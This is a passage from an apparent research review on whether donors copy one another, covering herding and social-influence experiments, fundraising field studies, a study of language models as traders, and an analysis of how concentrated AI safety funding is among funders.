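The results so far suggest that people herd less than the theory predicts, but in nearly all of these experiments, participants had equally good signals. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, varied the quality of the signals. Seven people guessed publicly in turn, with signals that were right 67% of the time. Other participants watched and then guessed in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

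Participants with the most accurate signals should never have followed the crowd. A signal that was 86% accurate gave odds of 6 to 1, while a run of identical public guesses gave at most about 4 to 1, because later guessers were partly copying and the run contained no more than two people's signals. But the average participant with an 86% signal followed the crowd once at least four more people had guessed against her than with her. This cost these participants so much that they would have earned more if they had never seen the public guesses.

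People with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake. They were barely more likely to follow a single contrary guess than their own signal, although following paid 1.75 times as much. Individuals also differed widely. March and Ziegelmeyer sorted participants into three groups of almost equal size: successful learners, conformists who herded too much, and dissenters who relied too much on themselves.

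Three further experiments tested possible causes. In one, participants saw other people's signals directly and did not have to infer them from guesses. Some with the best signals still deferred to others too readily, so part of the problem was that they combined evidence badly. In another, participants saw guesses from computer players they knew to be rational, and excessive herding got worse. The share of conformists was 44%, compared with 14% when participants saw signals. This fits the double-counting that Eyster and Rabin described. When the guesses came from other people, the share was 34%, apparently because participants were less sure what human guesses meant.

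These results weaken one of the theory's reassuring conclusions, that someone with strong private evidence will break a mistaken herd. A former employee who knows that an organization is doing poor work might see four respected donors support it, conclude that she must have missed something, and not share the evidence that other donors most need.

### How a favourite emerges

The urn experiments have only two options, one of which is right, whereas donors choose among dozens of organizations, many of them reasonable. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came closer to this situation in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard of.

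Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others among separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds offered the same songs and started with no downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop several times. If quality alone decided which songs succeeded, the worlds should have ended up with similar charts.

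Where people could see download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Success also became harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers made the social influence stronger. The best songs still rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

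If the same holds for donors, the most popular organization is unlikely to be one of the worst, but it may lead other decent organizations only because of an early gift or a mention in an influential post. If the past ten years were rerun, donors might have a different favourite. Since we can observe only one history, it is hard to tell whether an organization is popular because of luck or merit.

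False information about popularity can have lasting effects too. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of their 12,207 participants download counts in reverse order, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

That recovery was possible because people could listen to a song and know at once whether they liked it. Donors can't test an AI safety organization this way, so quality probably does less to limit the role of luck than it did in the song market. But donors who pay attention to funding gaps should spread out across organizations, which music listeners have no reason to do.

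Other experiments ask people for numbers, so researchers can measure how much a group's opinions converge. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates several times. When participants saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. A donor who hears several funders give similar estimates of an organization's value could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy if she does not know they have talked.

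Farrell replied the same year, in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that social influence improved the typical person's own estimate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the effect on group estimates depends on who influences whom. Group estimates became more accurate when everybody had similar influence, but were more likely to get worse when one central person had most of it. AI safety donors who all watch the same few funders look more like the centralized group, though nobody has run this experiment with them.

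### Seeing what others give

The experiments on urns, songs and estimates reward participants for choosing what they like or for being right. *Social Influence in Donation Behavior*, a 2026 preprint, reports four preregistered experiments on charitable giving with 1,491 participants. Participants first decided how much to give to each of 20 charities. For each charity, they then saw what five other people had given, one after another, and decided again. The researchers varied whether the others were generous or stingy and how much their gifts differed.

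People adjusted their gifts towards the ones they saw. In the fourth experiment, the only one with real money, participants could give up to 100 points, worth $1 in total. Those who saw generous gifts raised their own by about 7 points on average, while those who saw stingy gifts lowered theirs by about 8. Whether the other people agreed with one another made little difference to the average.

eLife published the preprint with three reviews. One reviewer found the evidence that other people's gifts affect later ones convincing, but noted that no group made both decisions without seeing other people's gifts in between. Repetition alone might therefore explain why each participant's gifts to different charities became more alike. This is less of a problem for the comparison between generous and stingy examples, since both groups decided twice. The reviewers also doubted the claim that people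 with psychopathic traits are more easily influenced. Such people tended to give less at first, so they had more room to increase their gifts after seeing generous ones.

The experiment measured how much people gave to each charity, so it provides little evidence about how they would choose between charities. It also doesn't establish that they learned anything about a charity's merit. In the fourth experiment, the influence carried over to new charities for which participants had not seen anyone else's gifts. A generous gift to one charity doesn't obviously reveal anything about the quality of another, so people were probably learning what size of gift was normal. If AI safety donors respond the same way, publicity about large gifts could increase how much they give without informing their choice of where to give.

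### When AI agents play the game

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested four language models as traders in an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the current price, earlier trades, and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

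In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their own signals. The AI agents did so 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, the price adjusted too slowly, which made herding the better choice in over a third of the AI agents' decisions. They never herded, and followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

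A third version, which kept the price fixed, is the closest to the donation examples, because giving a dollar to an organization costs a dollar no matter how many people have already given. The agents followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, and again failed to follow others on many occasions when they should have.

In their explanations, the agents valued the asset using only their own signal in nearly two thirds of cases, as if the earlier trades contained no information. They herded much more once Hansen and Lee told them when herding was optimal. So their independence came partly from failing to learn from others, and a model that reasoned better might well herd more.

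The agents' behaviour also depended on irrelevant details. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they traded in the wrong direction in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All four models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots that donors use in late 2026.

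The bigger difference is that Hansen and Lee gave each agent a private signal and listed the earlier trades separately, while a donor who just asks a chatbot where to give supplies no private signal. The chatbot has to rely on what it can find or has learned, which will include recommendation posts, fundraising pages and lists of past grants. A chatbot that rarely follows a crowd of traders could therefore still repeat the prevailing opinion of AI safety organizations.

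The study tentatively suggests a check for a donor who has met an organization's staff or read its work closely. If she describes both her impressions and other people's gifts to a chatbot, she should check whether its answer takes both into account, because the agents in the experiment had both kinds of evidence and mostly used one.

### From urns to charities

Participants in the urn experiments know exactly how reliable their own signals are and, usually, how reliable everyone else's are. Donors have to guess. They could never tell a recommender who is right 71% of the time from one who is right 69% of the time, although in theory that difference determines whether everyone copies her. Donors also often follow others because they believe the others know more, whereas most participants know that they are all equally well informed. Donors may therefore defer more readily than the average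 participant in Weizsäcker's data.

Participants also find out quickly whether they were right. Goeree and colleagues revealed which urn had been used after every sequence, and most groups played 20 or 30 sequences. Such practice may reduce the bias towards one's own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention one large experiment, with nearly 20,000 decisions, in which that bias almost disappeared. An AI safety donor may wait years for any sign of whether a grant did good, and may never learn whether it reduced the risk of catastrophe. She therefore has little chance to discover that she trusts the crowd too much or too little.

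Donors and laboratory subjects face stakes that differ in kind as well as in size. Students in the long-sequence experiments earned $1 for a right guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. A donor may give away $5,000, but she gets nothing back if she chooses well. Her friends' or colleagues' opinions of her choice may affect her more directly than its results do, and the urn experiments mostly leave out such motives.

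Everyone in an urn experiment is looking for the same right answer. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, criticized earlier studies for often assuming that people who watch each other would benefit from the same choices. In their task, the best options for different participants were similar but not identical. Participants still learned from one another, but treated others' findings as less reliable than their own. Donors with different priorities have a similar reason to give less weight to each other's gifts, but they must work out for themselves how much less.

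## Field studies of visible gifts, ratings and donor behaviour

Charities often tell potential donors what other people have given. Researchers have worked with some charities to choose at random which potential donors hear about a large gift. The two groups are otherwise alike, so if those who hear about the gift give more, it isn't because they already had better evidence about the charity. Grant records don't allow this comparison. None of these studies involved AI safety donors.

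Most of the studies measured how much people gave to one charity, and only a few looked at which charity they chose. Suppose one organization gets $60,000 a year from small donors and another gets $40,000. If publicity about large gifts leads everyone to give 10% more to the organization they already support, the shares stay at 60% and 40%. If it instead leads some of the second organization's donors to switch to the first, the total stays the same but the money becomes more concentrated. Publicity that raises gifts to only one organization would also increase its share, but researchers would have to track gifts to the others to see this.

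### Why a visible gift could attract others or replace them

Fundraisers routinely announce early gifts, even though the simplest economic model of charity implies that charities gain nothing by doing so. In that model, donors care about how much good work gets done and not about who pays for it, so each gift makes the next one less necessary. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, tried to explain why fundraisers announce early gifts anyway.

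In her model, a donor's satisfaction is √x + v√G, where x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total the charity receives, and v is 1 if the charity does useful work and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two donors have $3,000 each and both know that the charity is useful. If they give at the same time, each gives $1,000 and the charity gets $2,000, because at that point each donor values keeping another dollar as much as giving it.

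Now suppose the first donor can give only once, and the charity announces her gift before the second donor decides. She does best to give nothing. The second donor sees this and gives $1,500, so the charity raises $500 less than it would have without the announcement. The economist Hal Varian described this kind of free riding in 1994. Vesterlund objected that a charity would hardly refuse a second gift from the first donor. If she can give again, the total returns to $2,000, and the announcement makes no difference.

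Announcements become useful when donors don't know whether the charity is any good. If both donors think there is a 50% chance that it is useless, and neither investigates, they give only about $333 each. In Vesterlund's model, the first donor can pay to find out. The second donor sees her gift but not what she learned. If the gift is larger than she would have given without checking, he can infer that the charity is good, and he gives too. Vesterlund showed that a good charity can raise more this way than if everyone had known its quality from the start, because the first donor has to give generously to convince the second.

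She also cited a 20-hour telethon whose organizers switched roughly every 15 minutes between reading out pledges and not reading them out. Viewers gave $771 an hour when local presenters read out names and amounts, compared with $412 when they didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the organizers often departed from their schedule and some viewers may have timed their calls.

A first gift may have to be very large to work as a signal. Andreoni (2006) extended Vesterlund's model to charities of many different qualities. He pointed out that a lead donor (one who makes a large gift before the general appeal) has a reason to exaggerate a project's merit, because she wants others to help pay for it, so only an extraordinarily large gift is convincing (as explained in Huck and Rasul 2010, *Matched Fundraising*). If this is right, a $500,000 grant from a foundation that makes dozens of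 such grants a year may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Andreoni had earlier given a different reason for announcing gifts. If a project needs a minimum sum, each donor may hold back because they fear the others will not give. Seed money, which a charity collects before its public campaign, makes the target look reachable. A donor who responds to seed money for this reason may have learned nothing about the project's quality.

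Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of giving in sequence depends on what donors know. In *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), two people contributed to a common project, and they gave less in total when one went first than when both gave at once, as Varian had predicted. Some second movers punished a partner who had given little by giving less than would have been best for themselves, which made first movers more generous than the theory implies. *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) considered projects whose value only some donors know. If the informed donors go first, the others copy them and the total rises.

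### How much people give

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the idea about targets at the University of Central Florida, where a new centre for environmental policy wanted computers costing $3,000 each. They wrote to 3,000 households that had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different computer. The letters differed in how much of the price the centre already had and in whether donors would get their money back if the group missed its target.

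| Seed money the centre already had | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10% of the price) | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

Households told of the most seed money gave more than five times as much as those told of the least. The increase came from larger gifts, as the number over $20 rose from 13 to 69 while the number under $10 fell from 21 to 6. Because letters were assigned to households at random, prior knowledge of the centre can't explain the difference.

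The reason seed money worked is less clear. Households may have inferred that somebody trusted the centre, or thought their gift was now more likely to complete the purchase. Promising refunds raised donations by 21%. But even households promised a refund gave more than four times as much in total with the most seed money, so fear of losing money on a failed campaign can't be the whole explanation.

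The six computers were interchangeable, but only the two that started with $2,000 were fully funded. Compared with the two that started with $300, each had $1,700 more in seed money and attracted about $1,340 more from households. If small donors respond like this to real organizations, a large funder who gives first partly decides which of several equally good projects succeed. However, each household heard about only one computer, so the experiment doesn't show how donors choose between projects.

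In 2006, Huck and Rasul ran an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for music workshops for disadvantaged children. The appeal had no target to reach, because any extra money would pay for extra workshops. The opera sent one of four letters to each of 14,000 customers. One letter didn't mention a lead donor. Another announced that an anonymous donor was giving €60,000. In the other two, the same donor offered to add 50 cents or one euro to every euro that people gave, up to €60,000 in total.

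| Letter | Average gift | Average including the match |
|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | €74 | €74 |
| €60,000 gift announced | €132 | €132 |
| 50 cents added per euro | €101 | €151 |
| One euro added per euro | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the lead gift raised the average gift by more than three quarters. It had no detectable effect on the share of people who gave, which was about 4% with or without the announcement. So the announcement mainly led people who would have given anyway to give more.

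Matching did worse than the plain announcement. With a full match, people gave €92 on average, so some of the lead donor's money replaced money they would otherwise have given. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity should simply announce a large gift if the donor lets it choose. If the donor insists on a match, accepting is still better than having no lead donor. Huck and Rasul treat the lead donor's commitment as equally strong in all three letters, but some readers may have seen "up to" €60,000 as a weaker endorsement than a gift that didn't depend on what they gave.

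Matching can work better elsewhere. Huck's later summary, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which a match raised giving by 37%. Huck thinks this happened because poorer donors are more sensitive to the price of giving. He also recommends matching only the part of a gift above a threshold, such as slightly more than the donor gave last time. SFF matched donations to MIRI in 2025. The opera results raise the possibility that MIRI's supporters would have given more if SFF had announced its money outright, but opera customers in Munich are a poor guide to people who worry about AI, and nobody appears to have tried the comparison with them.

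In these experiments, people heard about gifts far larger than their own. *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution* (Shang and Croson, 2009) tested more ordinary gifts with 538 callers who were phoning an American public radio station to pledge money. Just before asking for an amount, the person answering the phone truthfully told some callers that another member had given $75, $180 or $300. Callers who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, compared with $106.72 for those who heard about no gift. The $75 gift, which was typical for the station, had no effect, and the results for $180 depended on the statistical method.

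The effect was reliable only for new members, who probably knew least about what people usually gave. It also seemed to last. A year later, 32% of the new members who had heard about the $300 gift gave again, compared with 12% of those who had heard nothing.

All these callers had already chosen the station, so the experiment could change how much they gave but could hardly change which organisation they gave to. They also probably learned little about a station they listened to from hearing about someone else's $300 gift. In related work, Shang and Croson found that information about other people's gifts changed people's beliefs about what others give and what amount is appropriate. Those whose beliefs changed more also gave more.

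Later studies had more mixed results. *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2015) repeated the radio experiment and found no effect, though most of the donors were renewing members, who hadn't responded the first time either. But renewing members may respond if the comparison takes their own history into account. In *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*, Croson and Shang told renewing members about a gift that was higher or lower than their own from the year before. The members' new donations moved towards that gift in both cases, so mentioning a small gift can cost a charity money.

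Hearing about a large gift can discourage people from giving. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* describes a mailing to people who had stopped giving to a nonprofit. Those who read about a relatively high gift were less likely to give than those who read about a low one, but those who did give gave more. Telling people how many others gave may have little effect. Shang and Croson mention an experiment in which a university told some students that 64% of their fellow students had contributed to its social funds, and told others that 46% had. In the first group 77% contributed, compared with 74.7% in the second.

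Many fundraising websites show donors every earlier gift. Smith, Windmeijer and Wright (2013), in *Peer effects in charitable giving*, analysed pages where runners sought charity sponsorship. When the average of past gifts was £10 higher, the next person gave £2.50 more. According to *Researchers reveal 'peer effect' really counts when it comes to charitable giving* (2012), a report on an earlier version of the study, one £100 gift typically raised the average later gift from £20 to £30, and the effect lasted for at least 20 more gifts. A single small gift lowered later gifts by about £5.

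Nobody assigned these gifts at random, so imitation is harder to separate from other causes. A runner who works at a bank may have richer friends than one who works at a school, and her page will show large gifts throughout even if no one copies anyone. A change in gift sizes after one unusually large gift is better evidence of imitation, because the runner and the charity stay the same, although several wealthy friends could still give at about the same time. Smith and colleagues found little sign that people took earlier gifts as evidence of the charity's quality. They thought people more likely used them to decide how much to give, which fits the laboratory experiments on donations. A social norm about how much to give has no obvious effect on whether donations become concentrated in a few charities.

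### When donors recognize the funder

The opera's lead donor was anonymous, so recipients could judge the gift only by its size. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2020) tested the effect of naming the donor. Karlan and List worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build up their farms and businesses. The charity wrote to 61,466 people who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe, and offered to add $2 to every $1 they gave. Half of the letters named the Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and the other half mentioned only an anonymous donor.

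Within three months, 1.06% of those who read about the Gates Foundation had given, compared with 0.84% of the others. The charity raised 44 cents per letter from the first group and 31 cents from the second, a 42% increase with only 22 more donors per 10,000 people. Everyone had the same matching offer, so the price of giving can't explain the difference.

Karlan and List think people took the foundation's support as a sign of quality, because it can afford to investigate charities thoroughly. This would explain why the effect was about five times as large among people who had previously given to poverty charities that the foundation also supported, since they were more likely to know what it does. In a separate survey, mentioning the foundation's support raised the share of people who considered TechnoServe a high-quality organization from 27% to 35%, but the difference was no longer statistically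 significant on the full five-point scale. Karlan and List also couldn't rule out that the famous name just caught people's attention or made them want to imitate a celebrity.

This experiment bears more directly on where people give, since everyone in it was new to TechnoServe. Some of them may have given money that would otherwise have gone to another charity, and others money they would otherwise have kept. We can't tell which from the gifts TechnoServe received.

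In another test, visitors to Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, saw a link to a list of organizations fighting child malnutrition. Some visitors were told that the Gates Foundation had chosen the organizations, while others saw the same list without an explanation. Here too, the name affected how much people gave. The list with the foundation's name raised twice as much money, but from no more donors. The experiment didn't test whether the name could move donors from one organization on the list to another.

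People who follow AI safety closely probably know the large funders as well as experienced poverty donors know the Gates Foundation. If Karlan and List are right about the mechanism, the names of Coefficient Giving and SFF should influence these people more than they influence the general public. This is a guess based on one charity's mailing, in which nearly 99% of recipients gave nothing whichever letter they got.

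### Which project gets the next gift

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors tested whether early support alone can make one project more successful than another. In 2014 they published experiments on four websites, including the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. On Kickstarter, they picked 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to 100 of them. According to *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success*, 70% of the projects they donated to attracted further gifts, compared with 39% of the others.

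*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) gives several possible reasons why a project that starts well keeps doing well: it may have been lucky, people may be copying earlier backers, or it may have qualities that backers gradually discover and researchers can't measure. The experimenters ignored quality when they chose where to give, so hidden merit can't account for the difference.

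This is the most direct field evidence on concentration. Similar projects ended up with different amounts of support because a stranger gave to one of them, much as early downloads changed which songs became popular. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the later backers would otherwise have given to a competing project or to none.

However, doubling the initial donation didn't double later success. If the first gift helps much more than the next ones, early support can help neglected projects get started without steadily widening the lead of a few favourites. For an AI safety project with no backers, a modest public grant might attract more extra money than the same grant to an organization that already has ten.

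The bandwagon effect was weaker on Change.org, a website for political petitions. When experimenters added 12 signatures to petitions, 66% of those petitions attracted at least one more, compared with 52% of those left alone. But the overall rate of signing didn't rise significantly. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later repeated the test with 400 petitions that were more alike (*Success breeds success in collective political behavior*). The more signatures they added, the more people signed, but the effect was small. Signing is free, so people may care less about what others think when signing a petition than when donating.

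Data from lending websites can show whether the crowd was right, because borrowers eventually repay or default. In *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, Zhang and Liu (2012) followed loan requests on the American site Prosper. Requests with more funding attracted more lenders, even after they allowed for lasting, unobserved differences between requests. Lenders also took the borrower's traits into account. They followed the crowd more readily if the borrower had an obvious weakness, such as a poor credit grade, and less readily if the borrower had a clear advantage, such as a friend's endorsement.

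This makes sense if lenders were asking why others had lent. When many people lend to a borrower with a poor credit grade, it suggests that they found some hidden strength, whereas many people lending to a borrower with a good grade may only be responding to the grade. Repayment data also fitted this explanation better than simple imitation. An AI safety donor could reason the same way and give more weight to several funders backing an unknown researcher than to several backing a famous one.

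Popularity can also discourage support. In *Crowdfunding Creative Ideas*, Kuppuswamy and Bayus used two years of Kickstarter data and found that projects with more past backers tended to attract fewer new ones. They suggest that visitors assumed others would provide the rest of the money. This is compatible with the experiment with random donations if people take a first gift as a sign that a project is worth a look, but a long list of backers as a sign that it doesn't need their help.

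Ratings are another visible judgement, and Charity Navigator's stars are among the best known. They reflect a charity's finances, accountability and transparency, but don't estimate how much good it does. A charity with more stars might attract more donations because of the stars or because donors already knew that it was well run. To separate the two, Yörük (2016) compared charities just above and just below the score needed for an additional star. These charities are nearly identical, so a jump in donations at the cutoff should be due to the star. Karlan and List report that he found such an effect for small charities but not for large ones.

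This is probably because donors already have an opinion of large charities, whereas a star rating may be most of what they know about a small one. AI safety has no star ratings, but a mention in a recommendation post may work in a similar way. If so, a mention should matter more to a new group that few donors have heard of than to MIRI.

In a laboratory experiment by Brown, Meer and Williams (2017), which Karlan and List also summarize, some participants saw an independent evaluator's reports on highly rated charities. The reports changed which charity participants chose, but not whether they gave or how much.

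That is almost the reverse of what happened at the opera and the radio station. The designs explain part of the contrast, since radio callers had no list of stations to choose from. But ratings are also made for comparing charities, while an announcement that someone gave $300 to one charity includes no comparison. Recommendation posts invite comparisons, so they resemble ratings more than the radio experiment. This suggests that they could affect how concentrated donations are even if they don't bring in new money.

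Many people don't look for such comparisons, though. Karlan and List cite Metzger and Günther (2019), who found that participants in a laboratory were less interested in a charity's effectiveness than in its administrative costs. Those who wanted information about effectiveness gave more to the charities that scored well. In a mailing by Karlan and Wood (2016), adding a few paragraphs about a scientific study of the charity's impact had no effect on average, but donors who had previously given large amounts gave more and those who had given small amounts gave less. Donors who read long posts about AI safety organizations are probably more like the laboratory participants who wanted information about effectiveness, and may be easier to redirect than typical donors.

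### When a grant leaves less for others to do

Standard theory predicts that donors who care only about results will cut their own gifts by a dollar for every dollar somebody else gives, which economists call complete crowding out. If people also get satisfaction from giving, crowding out is only partial. Shang and Croson reviewed studies based on surveys and tax returns, and reported that they generally don't find complete crowding out. The studies disagree about whether people give more or less when others give more.

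Donation records are hard to interpret partly because grants aren't made at random. The records will look like crowding in if good news about an organization leads both a foundation and small donors to give more, and like crowding out if the foundation steps in because small donors have left. In the seed money and opera experiments, who heard about a large gift was random, and hearing about it led people to give more.

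However, these experiments are a doubtful guide to large grants in AI safety, because in each one the charity told people that it needed more money. The Florida letters gave the exact sum still missing, and the opera wrote that €60,000 was not enough to pay for the whole project. Someone who sees a $5 million grant in a foundation's database gets no such assurance. She might think that the organization must be excellent, or that it has all the money it can use, and the experiments don't show which thought would have more effect on her giving.

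Donors can face a hard choice even when a large funder is open about how much room for more funding is left. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for GiveWell's work in global health. It acknowledged that further money would achieve less there than in the past couple of years, and that to some degree it would be rational for donors to give elsewhere. Earlier that year, GiveWell had lowered its bar for new grants from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six. A global health donor can use these figures to estimate how much less her gift will now achieve. If a large funder made a similar commitment to an AI safety organization, small donors would have no such benchmark and would have to ask the organization what it could still do with their money.

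## What AI safety grant records show about concentration

A donor who looks up AI safety grants will mostly see the decisions of one organization. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists in its bulletin of funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. The money clearly comes from few funders, but it is much harder to find out from public records whether other donors copy them.

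### Each funder's share

Manifund lists 13 funders, some of them new. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss grantmaker, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work mainly in Europe and Asia. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety careers and makes small grants, and the GTR AI Safety Fund gives away money from the German investor Jan Beckers.

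| Funder | 2025 giving ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 giving ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
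| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one funder gives everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts. The index is 0.54 for 2025 (0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² plus four much smaller terms) and 0.33 for 2026 (0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² plus the remaining terms). Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is just under two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

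Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles. The other funders' combined giving rises from $157 million to $852 million, and more than a third of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation.

### How reliable the figures are

Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses. Coefficient is so much bigger than the other funders that no plausible correction would change the overall finding for 2025, but the 2026 share could be off by a lot.

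These figures include some money for other causes. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share drops to 67%. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks. Coefficient's share of expected giving is 54% if all of that money goes to AI, 48% if the same proportion does as in 2025, and 37% if only half does. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare.

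Other grants are missing from the database. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, which is more than its database shows for the entire AI fund. The database entries for the two funds in 2026 add up to $287 million so far. They leave out the $160 million grant announced in July, more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Even if all three grants are counted in full toward 2026, only about $527 million of the expected $1 billion is accounted for.

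Data is also missing for smaller funders. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that was given in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 70%.

Some of the figures are forecasts. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. Such forecasts can be far off. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but the round's recommendations came to $63 million.

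Double counting is a small problem. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that money may appear twice, but it is only 0.3% of the total. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants, but removing BlueDot from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient's share by only 0.3 percentage points.

It is harder to decide what counts as one funder. Coefficient mainly grants Moskovitz's money, but he is also funding $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving these sums from the other two funders' totals to Coefficient's raises its share from 54% to 56%. The 56% figure is the right one for considering what would happen if Moskovitz stopped giving, but 54% is a better measure of reliance on one organization's judgement, because SFF and Lightcone Commons use their own evaluators.

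### Why concentration is not evidence of herding

Coefficient's squared share contributes 0.52 to the 2025 index, and the other seven funders with recorded giving add only 0.02 combined. Coefficient is large because Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and he and Tuna decided to give away most of the resulting fortune. The index would be the same if they had made the same grants in secret, so that nobody could have copied them.

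Herding can also happen without making funders more concentrated. If a hundred donors follow the same recommendation post and give $5,000 each to one organization, each is still a tiny funder, and the index of funder concentration barely changes. The effect would appear in a measure of how concentrated the money is among recipients.

The two measures can differ greatly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $9.16 million for 34 projects in its round for the second half of that year, excluding a parallel programme published in the same list. The round's funders were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit. The largest recipient, the Center for AI Safety, got just under 10%. The index among recipients was about 0.055, as if 18 projects had received equal amounts. So a field with very few funders may still support many organizations if those funders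 spread their money.

Calculating the same index for all of AI safety would require every funder's grant list. Even then, a high number would not show whether donors had copied each other or had all recognized the best organizations.

Donors might also agree because they think alike. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to a few small communities, including the rationalists, who gathered around one blog and one writer's essays, and later the effective altruists. They cite other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and partly accept it. Donors who have read the same essays and use the same methods of calculation will probably reach similar conclusions about an organization without knowing what anyone else gave. Their errors would be similar too, so this kind of agreement can be as harmful as copying, and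 hiding other people's gifts from them would not fix it.

### What would show that donors copy

Donors are copying a large funder if, with the same evidence about the recipient, they would have been less likely to support it without the funder's grant. The hard part is estimating what they would have done without the grant.

The number of grantees two funders share doesn't by itself show copying, because funders who independently recognize the same good organizations will also overlap. Suppose 400 organizations need money, and Coefficient and SFF each fund 100 of them. If both chose at random, they would share about 25 grantees, so a researcher who found 60 might suspect copying. But if only 150 of the 400 are any good, and each funder can tell which and picks 100 of them without knowing the other's choices, they would share about 67, slightly more than the researcher found.

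The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) includes grants from Lightspeed Grants in its 2023 list. Lightspeed ran at the same time as SFF's own process with different evaluators, and Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed is listed as a funder of 95 projects, including 11 of the 34 that SFF's process chose. SFF says its evaluators worked out their amounts after Lightspeed's and took those into account to avoid giving any applicant too much.

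This makes the overlap very hard to interpret. A Lightspeed grant may have made a project look better, but it also left less of the project's budget to fill. If these two effects were equally strong, SFF would appear to have ignored Lightspeed's grants even though they had affected its decisions. The same could be true of Coefficient and any donor who cares about room for more funding, so a lack of extra overlap would not prove that large grants have no influence.

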